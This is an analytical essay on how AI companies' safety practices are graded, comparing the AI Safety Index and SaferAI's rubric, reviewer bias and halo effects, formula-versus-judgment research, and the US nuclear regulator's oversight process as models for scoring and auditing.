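Reviewers can also treat companies differently even when no dispute or fee is involved. The Index's evidence sheets describe military work at most of the nine companies. OpenAI signed a $200 million Pentagon contract and partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, and xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". But the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, whose engagements they called "questionable".

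Reviewers had some reason to single out Anthropic. News reports linked its Claude model to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 170 people, mostly young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. But Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Reviewers may have held Anthropic to a higher standard because they expected more of it, or they may just have read more about it in the news.

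Reviewers probably weren't hostile to Anthropic in general, since they gave it the best grade in the domain, a B-, and praised its limits on surveillance. FLI publishes only some of the reviewers' remarks, so a reviewer may have marked down OpenAI or Google for military work without the published remarks showing it. A rubric with a separate score for military use would have settled this, because the scorer would have had to score all nine companies on it.

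### Opinions built into criteria and evidence

Whoever writes the criteria decides what a good company does, and that decision can favour particular companies before anyone starts scoring. One of the Index's indicators asks whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The grading sheet omits that FLI organised the statement, and presents endorsement as a sign of restraint and "precautionary governance norms". A company that thinks a ban would be unworkable or harmful can lose marks for disagreeing with its grader on policy.

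Another indicator gives companies credit for answering FLI's survey. This is easier to defend because the answers give reviewers useful information, but a company then benefits twice, from answering and from what its answers reveal.

With equal weights within the domain, these two indicators together make up 1/30 of the overall score, so the difference between an A and an F on both is worth 0.13 grade points. This is small, but Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only a few employees signed, none of them in leadership.

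The Index also devotes a domain to existential safety, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. The ranking hardly depends on this domain, which some readers will think matters more than the other five combined and others will think is speculative. If FLI dropped it, every company's score would stay the same or rise, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could change places, assuming that FLI rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter.

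Evidence sheets can convey opinions through their wording. FLI's sheet says that OpenAI "quietly removed" military uses from its list of prohibited uses, and that Meta moved to "actively courting" defence work. Both descriptions may be fair, but they are judgments that every reviewer reads before grading.

SaferAI's rubric has a different problem, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes to the list of companies and to the results, but they don't explain how SaferAI helped or whether the same people later scored the framework. G42 came third mainly because it scored 38% on risk governance. With the median governance score of 20%, its total would have been about 20% and it would have come fifth. An outside scorer could check just G42's scores on the governance criteria, using the quotations and reasons that SaferAI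 publishes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a more limited conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page and say that the scores were final before that date, that Klyman had no part in the project afterwards, and that a co-author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. The review is the more useful safeguard, because people usually discuss a job before they start it and the date alone doesn't rule out influence. The yes-or-no indicators and double scoring also left little room for favouritism, and Google's score fell by 6 points in that edition.

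### A test for the halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. The officers' ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves could plausibly be. Thorndike concluded that an officer's general impression of a man influenced every rating.

The halo effect can also influence ratings of companies. Brown and Perry (1994) examined *Fortune* magazine's survey of America's most admired companies, in which executives and analysts rate companies on attributes such as product quality and social responsibility. The ratings strongly reflected companies' past financial results, even on attributes that have little to do with finances. The rater effect in sustainability ratings follows the same pattern.

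*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* describes a recent case in which a bank's panel rated ten software platforms on nine dimensions after watching demonstrations. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores rise and fall together, was 0.98 out of 1. Eight of the nine dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, since a platform's memory and its support for industry standards shouldn't be so closely related. But some of the platforms may have been better all round. The bank hadn't kept individual raters' scores, so nobody could test which explanation was right.

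The same kind of test is possible for AI companies. The table uses the Index's letter grades, converted to grade points, and SaferAI's scores for the four main parts of its rubric.

| Correlation | AI Safety Index, nine companies | SaferAI, twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| An example pair | 0.94 (Risk Assessment and Information Sharing) | 0.47 (risk identification and risk governance) |
| The same pair, for the five companies in both | 0.95 | 0.66 |
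| Average of all pairs | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Lowest pair | 0.60 (Risk Assessment and Current Harms) | 0.38 (risk analysis and risk governance) |
| Highest pair | 0.97 (Existential Safety and Information Sharing) | 0.91 (risk identification and risk analysis) |

The panel's grades are more alike across topics than the rubric's scores. Cronbach's alpha is about 0.97 for the Index and 0.83 for SaferAI, though part of the gap is due to the Index having more domains, which raises alpha.

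This doesn't show that the panel was biased, partly because the schemes cover different companies. Four of the nine companies in the Index have no safety framework and publish little, so they get low grades in almost every category. SaferAI left such companies out. Adding four companies with zeros in every part to SaferAI's twelve would raise the correlation between risk identification and governance from 0.47 to 0.73, even with the original twelve companies' scores unchanged.

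The domains also share real causes. A company with a large safety team and a culture of openness will probably run more tests and disclose more about its models. It also gets credit for its tests only if it tells reviewers about them, so Risk Assessment partly measures disclosure, as Information Sharing does. The correlations are also imprecise because there are so few companies. If we treat the companies as a random sample, the plausible range is roughly 0.75 to 0.99 for the Index's example pair and -0.14 to 0.82 for SaferAI's, and these ranges overlap.

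One pattern in the Index does fit a halo effect. The five pairs of domains that include Current Harms have an average correlation of 0.72, while the other ten average 0.92. Current Harms has the most outside measurements, such as benchmark results, which leave less room for a reviewer's general impression of a company to affect the grade. But it is also the domain least concerned with what companies write about themselves, so the lower correlation may reflect a real difference from the other domains.

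SaferAI's governance scores came from a different first scorer than its scores for the other three parts. If halo effects were strong, those three parts should correlate much more strongly with one another than with governance. Their average correlation is 0.67 with one another and 0.53 with governance. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and governance's highest correlation, with risk treatment, is 0.74 despite the different first scorers.

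FLI could run a better test with the individual grades it already has. It could take each reviewer's grade for a company in a domain and subtract the panel's average for that company and domain. If a reviewer was harsher than the rest of the panel on both Meta's testing and its governance, real differences between companies couldn't explain it, because the subtraction removes them. The reviewer might still know something about Meta that the others don't, but FLI could ask the reviewer about that.

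### Reducing the influence of opinions

Disclosure would be the easiest change to make. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on them. The institute could ask its own reviewers the same questions and print the answers beside their biographies. Readers would then learn about Russell's testimony from the Index instead of a newspaper.

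A stricter remedy is recusal, in which a reviewer with a conflict doesn't grade the company concerned. Under a strict rule, Russell would have sat out OpenAI and xAI, and Revanur would have sat out OpenAI. Having fewer reviewers makes the average less reliable. Going from four to two raises the typical error by about 40% if their errors are independent. Recusal can also create bias. Suppose one of four reviewers is a full grade point stricter than the others with every company but doesn't grade OpenAI. That reviewer lowers every other company's average by 0.25 points and leaves OpenAI's unchanged. If this happened in all six domains, it would close about two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The publisher could correct for this by adjusting each reviewer's grades for their usual strictness, or avoid it by having the reviewer sit out the whole domain.

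Blinding, or hiding each company's name from the graders, would be hard with a full evidence sheet because any expert would recognise Anthropic from its dispute with the Pentagon or xAI from the Grok scandal. It is more practical for short passages. SaferAI could give a scorer only the sentences about internal audit, for example, with company and model names removed, although a scorer who knows the frameworks well might still recognise the style.

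Blinding also removes relevant knowledge. In the earlier example, neither reviewer could use the company's record of meeting or missing deadlines. Grading in two stages would let them use it. Reviewers would first grade the text without the name, then learn which company wrote it, and could change the grade if they gave a written reason. The publisher could compare the two grades to see how much the name mattered, and readers could judge whether the reasons concerned the company's conduct or its reputation.

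To weaken halo effects, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* recommends requiring separate evidence for each dimension and scoring dimensions in different sessions or with different specialists. The Index already does some of this by using a separate sheet for each domain and not asking every reviewer to grade all six. A stricter version would limit each reviewer to one domain. One reviewer's opinion of a company could then affect only a sixth of its score, though FLI would need 18 reviewers to have three in each domain.

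Brown and Perry proposed correcting the *Fortune* survey statistically by estimating how much of each rating past financial performance can predict and keeping only the remainder. Safety grades for AI companies have no obvious equivalent of financial performance to adjust for. A publisher could survey companies' general reputation for safety and adjust for that, but some companies have earned their reputation, so the adjustment would remove the deserved part of their grades along with the halo effect. Nine companies are also too few for a reliable estimate.

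A simpler method is for the publisher to recalculate every score leaving out each reviewer in turn, then report the highest and lowest result for each company. If OpenAI's score stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 whichever reviewer was left out, readers would know that no single reviewer's opinion had much effect, and FLI wouldn't have to reveal anyone's grades. If it rose to 2.6 without one reviewer, FLI should find out why before publishing, because that reviewer might be hostile or might be the only one who had noticed a serious problem.

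This check can't detect an opinion that the whole panel shares. If all seven reviewers distrusted Meta for the same bad reason, removing any one of them would barely change its grade. To guard against that, FLI would have to recruit some reviewers who think better of Meta than the current panel does.

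## Ways to combine expert judgment with fixed criteria

Besides recruiting reviewers with different opinions, a publisher can leave some of the grading to experts and the rest to fixed rules. Psychologists have studied a version of this choice since the 1950s by asking whether people who have gathered the evidence about a case should combine it in their heads or with a formula.

### Formulas against judgment

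In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts with predictions from formulas. The predictions were about outcomes that researchers could later check, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' profession and experience made little difference.

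The formula doesn't even need good weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes brought together five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several factors. The table shows how closely their predictions and those of three kinds of formula correlated with the true outcome. The random weights were random only in size, so each factor still counted in the right direction.

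| Outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
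| Values that experimenters assigned to shapes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights outperformed human judgment in every comparison, and outperformed fitted weights in three of the four studies that tested both. Fitted weights do badly when there are few cases to learn from. Dawes says fitting requires 15 to 20 cases per factor, so fitting weights for the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators would require at least 555 companies with known outcomes.

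Some of these figures are uncertain. For example, the 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from an admissions committee's scores for only 23 students, and its plausible range is about -0.24 to 0.56. The consistency across studies is more convincing than any single figure.

Dawes argued that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find into an overall judgment. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then judged the overall severity. The overall judgments did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the features did. If the same is true of safety panels, experts should score each part and a formula should combine the scores.

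### Whether the finding carries over

All these studies had an outcome to predict, but developer safety has no agreed outcome yet. Researchers therefore cannot directly test whether a formula or a panel grades companies more accurately.

Dawes discusses a similar problem in admissions, where a committee may want students who will flourish professionally decades later but can't measure that when it chooses them. He suggests that the committee should still pick factors that probably predict this and add them up. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from cases where someone could measure the outcome.

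Dawes's best example without a measured outcome is the choice of bullets for the Denver police. In 1974, the police wanted to adopt hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, which gave three criteria: stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

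The weights had a limited effect, because all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet whatever the weights. The same is true of part of the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could rank any of those six above them. The weights do affect whether Meta ranks above Z.ai, because Meta does better in most domains but worse in Current Harms.

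Weights also matter less when scores rise and fall together. Suppose one publisher counts topic Y twice as much as topic X, and another does the reverse. If the two topics have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the publishers' totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 for unrelated topics and 0.98 when *r* is 0.85, the average correlation between the Index's domains. A publisher therefore shouldn't spend years searching for perfect domain weights, although different weights can still reverse the ranking of two companies with nearly equal scores.

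The case for adding up scores depends on three conditions, which safety grading only partly meets. Each criterion must be known to count for or against a company, which is doubtful for releasing a model's weights, because release helps both privacy and misuse. The scores must also have a similar spread, because a topic on which companies barely differ has little effect on their ranking. Existential Safety grades have a standard deviation of 0.57 grade points, compared with 0.90 to 1.04 in the other five domains, so that domain influences the ranking less than its equal weight suggests. Finally, the experts and the formula must have the same information, because an expert who knows an important fact that the formula omits may well do better.

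Adding up scores can also miss how topics interact, as when a company has a whistleblowing policy but ignores it. This may be less serious than it sounds. In the experiment with shapes, the true values came from multiplying the factors in pairs, yet simple sums of the factors had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. Addition fails mainly when some factors are much higher than others.

For those cases, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests a formula that multiplies. It combines effectiveness (E), adherence (A) and assurance (S):

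overall = (w₁ × E) × (w₂ × A) × (w₃ × S)

With all weights at 1, a framework scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets a product of 0.072, while one scoring 0.5 on everything gets 0.125. Averaging would reverse their order. The weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a publisher would have to use the weights as exponents, as in E² × A × S.

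### When experts should overrule a formula

Meehl gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose the formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The broken leg is decisive, but too rare for any formula to include. Proof that a company had falsified its safety tests would be a similar reason to override a rubric.

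Experts who can override a formula may see exceptions everywhere. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. A formula's mistakes are easier to notice than an expert's, which look like reasonable judgments.

A publisher can work out how reliable overrides have to be. If a correct override removes *a* points of error and a mistaken one adds *b* points, overriding helps on average only when the chance of being right is above

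b / (a + b)

If a correct expert override removes 10 points of error from a rubric score and a mistaken one adds 10, overrides reduce error on average only when experts are right more than half the time. If a correct override removes 30 points and a mistaken one adds 10, being right more than a quarter of the time is enough. This supports limiting overrides to facts that would change a score substantially, though without a known outcome to check scores against, the publisher has to guess how much error correct overrides remove and mistaken ones add.

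### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol for business decisions such as buying a company. They describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). For safety grades, it would work like this:

1. The publisher chooses a handful of topics in advance, such as outside testing and control over releases.
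2. Experts score each topic separately on an anchored scale, using only the evidence on that topic and ignoring how important it is.
3. The publisher shows them the complete set of scores.
4. The experts discuss the company as a whole for the first time, then give an overall grade by judgment.

The exception is that a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at a company one plans to buy, can end the process early. The protocol has no fixed weights because, its designers argue, executives would reject them and they cannot account for interactions between topics. Only the second reason matters much to a publisher of safety grades.

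The main evidence comes from the Israeli army, where in 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old impressions had. An intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits also helped predict performance, and combining it with the average worked best. Holistic judgment can therefore improve an assessment if it comes after the separate scores. However, the test involved recruits whose performance the army could measure, and the protocol's designers had no figures yet on how well it works for business decisions.

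For safety grades, the main gains would be better agreement among reviewers and a weaker halo effect, because they couldn't let an early impression decide everything. Readers could also see the separate scores if the publisher printed them. The final step would still be hard to reproduce, and a hostile reviewer could mark a company down on every topic.

The AI Safety Index is already close to this design in its Safety Frameworks domain, where reviewers work from SaferAI's indicators but give each company only one letter grade. The Future of Life Institute could first ask reviewers to score each company on SaferAI's four headings. With nine companies, each reviewer would enter 36 extra scores, and readers could compare the panel's scores with SaferAI's on each heading.

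A venture capital firm that uses the protocol also compares each founder with specific founders it has met. Reviewers might find it easier to say that a company's testing resembles OpenAI's than to give it a C. But comparisons alone can't show that the whole industry is failing, so the Index would still need its absolute scale.

### Delphi rounds

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a Delphi study in which experts see the combined grades and an anonymous summary of everyone's written reasons, then meet, discuss and regrade. They can repeat these steps until they agree, but they don't have to, and the final report covers any remaining disagreement.

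Suppose four reviewers give a company's outside testing a B, a C, a C and an F, for an average of 1.75. The reviewer who gave the F knows that the outside testers had access to the model for only one day. After hearing this, the others lower their grades to a C, a D+ and a D+. The reviewer who gave the F raises it to a D- after learning that the testers published their full results. The new average is about 1.3 and reflects information that no reviewer had in full at the start.

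The same change could also happen because the harsh reviewer is the most famous person on the panel. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledge that participants may follow leading experts instead of the best arguments. A publisher could reduce this risk by holding the discussion anonymously in writing, and could ask anyone who changed a grade to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. It should also print the average grade from before the discussion, since a second panel might not agree with the grade the first panel settled on.

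Delphi studies take a lot of time, and busy experts may drop out, so these studies are most useful for the few questions where first-round grades differ widely.

### Two scorers and an adjudicator

Double scoring suits narrower criteria. Two people score every criterion without seeing each other's work, and a third person settles any differences after reading both sets of reasons. The Transparency Index and the White House study used double scoring but settled differences by discussion within the team. A third person from outside the team would be less likely to defer to a senior colleague.

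Suppose each scorer gets 15% of yes-or-no indicators wrong, independently of the other. They will disagree on 25.5% of them (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), close to the 24.4% in the White House study. If the adjudicator is also wrong 15% of the time, the final error rate is

0.15² + 0.255 × 0.15 ≈ 6.1%

This is less than half the error rate of a single scorer. But the calculation assumes that every indicator has a right answer and that scorers err independently. If vague wording misleads both scorers in the same way, they will agree and the adjudicator will never see the problem.

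The main drawback is the extra work, because SaferAI would need a second person to give all 780 scores from scratch. That person could instead score a random fifth. If the two scorers agreed on 80% of those 156 scores, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 74% and 86%, which is precise enough for readers to judge roughly how reliable the ratings are.

### A formula that the panel can overrule

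A publisher can also begin with a formula score and let experts change it under strict rules:

1. Scorers apply a fixed rubric with published weights.
2. The panel looks for decisive facts that the rubric missed or handled badly.
3. A large majority of the panel must agree to any change.
4. The publisher prints the original score, the new score and the reason.
5. Each year, it reviews all the changes and adds a criterion for any kind of fact that keeps recurring.

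The fifth step keeps exceptions from becoming a second, unwritten rubric. The table compares all four designs with a panel that gives only overall grades.

| Design | Agreement | Reproducibility | Openness of reasoning | Seeing past paperwork | Resistance to existing opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts before the whole | Probably better | Better for the parts only | Better if the publisher prints the parts | No change | Better against halo effects, not hostility |
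| Delphi rounds | Better within the panel | Uncertain | Better, since reasons are compulsory | Slightly better if experts share what they know | Mixed, since leading experts may sway others |
| Double scoring | Better, and easy to measure | Better | Better if the publisher prints both scores | No change, or worse if criteria cover only documents | Better against one person's bias, not a shared one |
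| Formula with overrides | High, except on overrides | High, except on overrides | Best of the four | Depends on the criteria and on what the panel knows | Good while overrides are rare |

None of the four does much to help graders see past paperwork, because that depends mainly on the evidence they receive.

### How the United States changed its nuclear plant ratings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used both judgment-based grades and a fixed system with overrides. In the 1970s, it gave reactors letter grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, reports in *Reactor Oversight Process* that Three Mile Island had Bs shortly before its partial meltdown in 1979.

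After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission graded every nuclear plant in a few broad areas, such as operations and maintenance, every 12 to 24 months. From the late 1980s, senior managers also met to decide which plants belonged on a Watch List. Listed plants usually had to shut down for a year or two to fix their problems, which could cost $250 million to $500 million.

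The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) records complaints that Watch List decisions were subjective and unpredictable, and that regional offices treated plants differently. Regional heads could also veto the managers' decisions, and the results sometimes didn't fit the plant's data. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (Lochbaum, 2014), a critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that the broad grades made it easy to pick examples that supported "preconceived notions".

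NRC staff first proposed adding up scores for inspection findings. The commissioners had doubts about that kind of scoring, and the industry suggested using thresholds instead. After a six-month trial at eight sites, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process at every plant in April 2000. NRC's *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel* lists its aims, one of which was that subjective judgments should not be "central features". The process works as follows:

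1. Plant owners report nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter.
2. Inspectors check the owners' figures and examine matters that the indicators don't cover. They grade each problem they find by how much it matters for safety.
3. Indicators and inspection findings have thresholds with the same meaning, so crossing either kind has the same consequences.
4. A table called the Action Matrix uses the results to place each reactor in one of five columns.

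Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains that reactors in Column 1 of the matrix get only routine oversight. Those in Columns 2 and 3 get extra attention from a regional office, and those in Columns 4 and 5 get it from headquarters. Because the matrix uses thresholds rather than an average, good results in one area don't cancel bad results in another.

The NRC can still depart from the matrix in either direction. NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* says that each departure requires approval from the Executive Director for Operations and that staff review its causes. The commissioners also told staff to minimize departures and explain them publicly. Regional heads had more freedom to overrule the Watch List, which was one of critics' complaints.

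An evaluation panel that included industry, state and public-interest representatives called the new process a "notable improvement" after its first year. But the panel's findings in NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel Final Report* (2001) include several objections. Some members of the public thought the NRC should push plants to keep improving, not just stay above a threshold. Others thought it relied too heavily on existing tools for estimating risk.

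The panel also reported a dispute about early warnings. Under the old system, staff tried to predict a plant's decline from minor problems. The NRC now waits until a plant crosses a threshold, on the assumption that plants seldom fall straight from the best column to the worst. Waiting may be reasonable for reactors, whose equipment changes slowly, but it is riskier for AI companies, which can release a much more capable model within months.

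The NRC also had difficulty assessing safety culture. It at first expected poor culture to show up in its indicators and inspection findings, but in 2006 it revised the process to address culture more fully. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem because it focuses on practices that outsiders can document.

The evidence that the change worked is mostly opinion. In a survey described in NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*, industry respondents said the process was more objective, while other outside groups didn't answer the question. Lochbaum's view that it is "less imperfect" than the old system may count for more because he is a critic.

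The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) complained that seven reactors had spent at least half of the system's first decade with known shortfalls. That criticism is more about what the NRC did with its ratings than about the ratings themselves, and the group could make it only because the ratings were public. The NRC still uses the system and issued a new version of its assessment manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), in May.

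A publisher of AI safety grades could copy the thresholds and the rules for overrides, but not the use of inspectors who can enter a plant and check whether the owner's figures are true.

### Two invented companies

Suppose a publisher grades two invented companies, Cedar and Hazel, using a formula with overrides. Two people score each criterion from 0 to 100, and an adjudicator resolves any disagreements.

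| Criterion | Weight | Cedar | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 25% | 75 | 50 |
| Review by outsiders | 20% | 50 | 75 |
| Safeguards | 25% | 75 | 50 |
| Control over release decisions | 15% | 75 | 50 |
| Whistleblower protection | 15% | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 100% | 66.25 | 58.75 |

Cedar got 75 for control over releases because its policy forbids releasing a model that fails a safety test. A newspaper then reveals that Cedar released its latest model after the model had failed a safety test, and Cedar confirms the story. Four of the five panel members vote to cut the score from 75 to 10. Cedar's total falls by 9.75 points (0.15 × 65) to 56.5, which puts Hazel ahead by 2.25.

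One member also wants to cut Cedar's score for testing, arguing that a company that ignores its test results can't be serious about testing. The others refuse because the test did find the problem, so lowering that score too would be a halo effect.

The publisher prints both totals and the reason, so readers who disagree with the panel can identify which score they dispute. For example, a reader who thinks control over releases deserves 25 rather than 10 can calculate that the companies would then tie at 58.75.

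The publisher should still be careful about naming a winner. If each criterion score is typically off by 10 points, independently of the others, the gap between the two companies is typically off by about 6.5 points. Neither Cedar's original lead of 7.5 points nor Hazel's lead of 2.25 is twice that size. The override gives readers important information about Cedar, but it doesn't establish that Hazel is safer overall.

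### What auditing proposals have settled

Auditors could supply the inside evidence that all these designs lack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims and practices using confidential information. Two SaferAI researchers and Robert Trager, a member of the Future of Life Institute's panel, are among the many authors, although authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

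The proposal combines rules with judgment. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own tests and criteria, and they could widen an audit if they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and want an official body to oversee the auditors.

One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. At Level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Publishers of safety grades could use similar levels to distinguish a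 B based on a company's own documents from one based on interviews and internal records.

None of the eight principles in Brundage and colleagues' proposal sets weights or a formula for an overall grade. Audit reports would give conclusions, reasons and recommendations, so a publisher that wanted to rank companies would still have to choose how to combine them. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, which would be awkward for an index published twice a year.

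The White House has decided even less about how audits should work. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Unless those standards also cover how auditors reach and report their conclusions, readers may be unable to compare the companies' audits.
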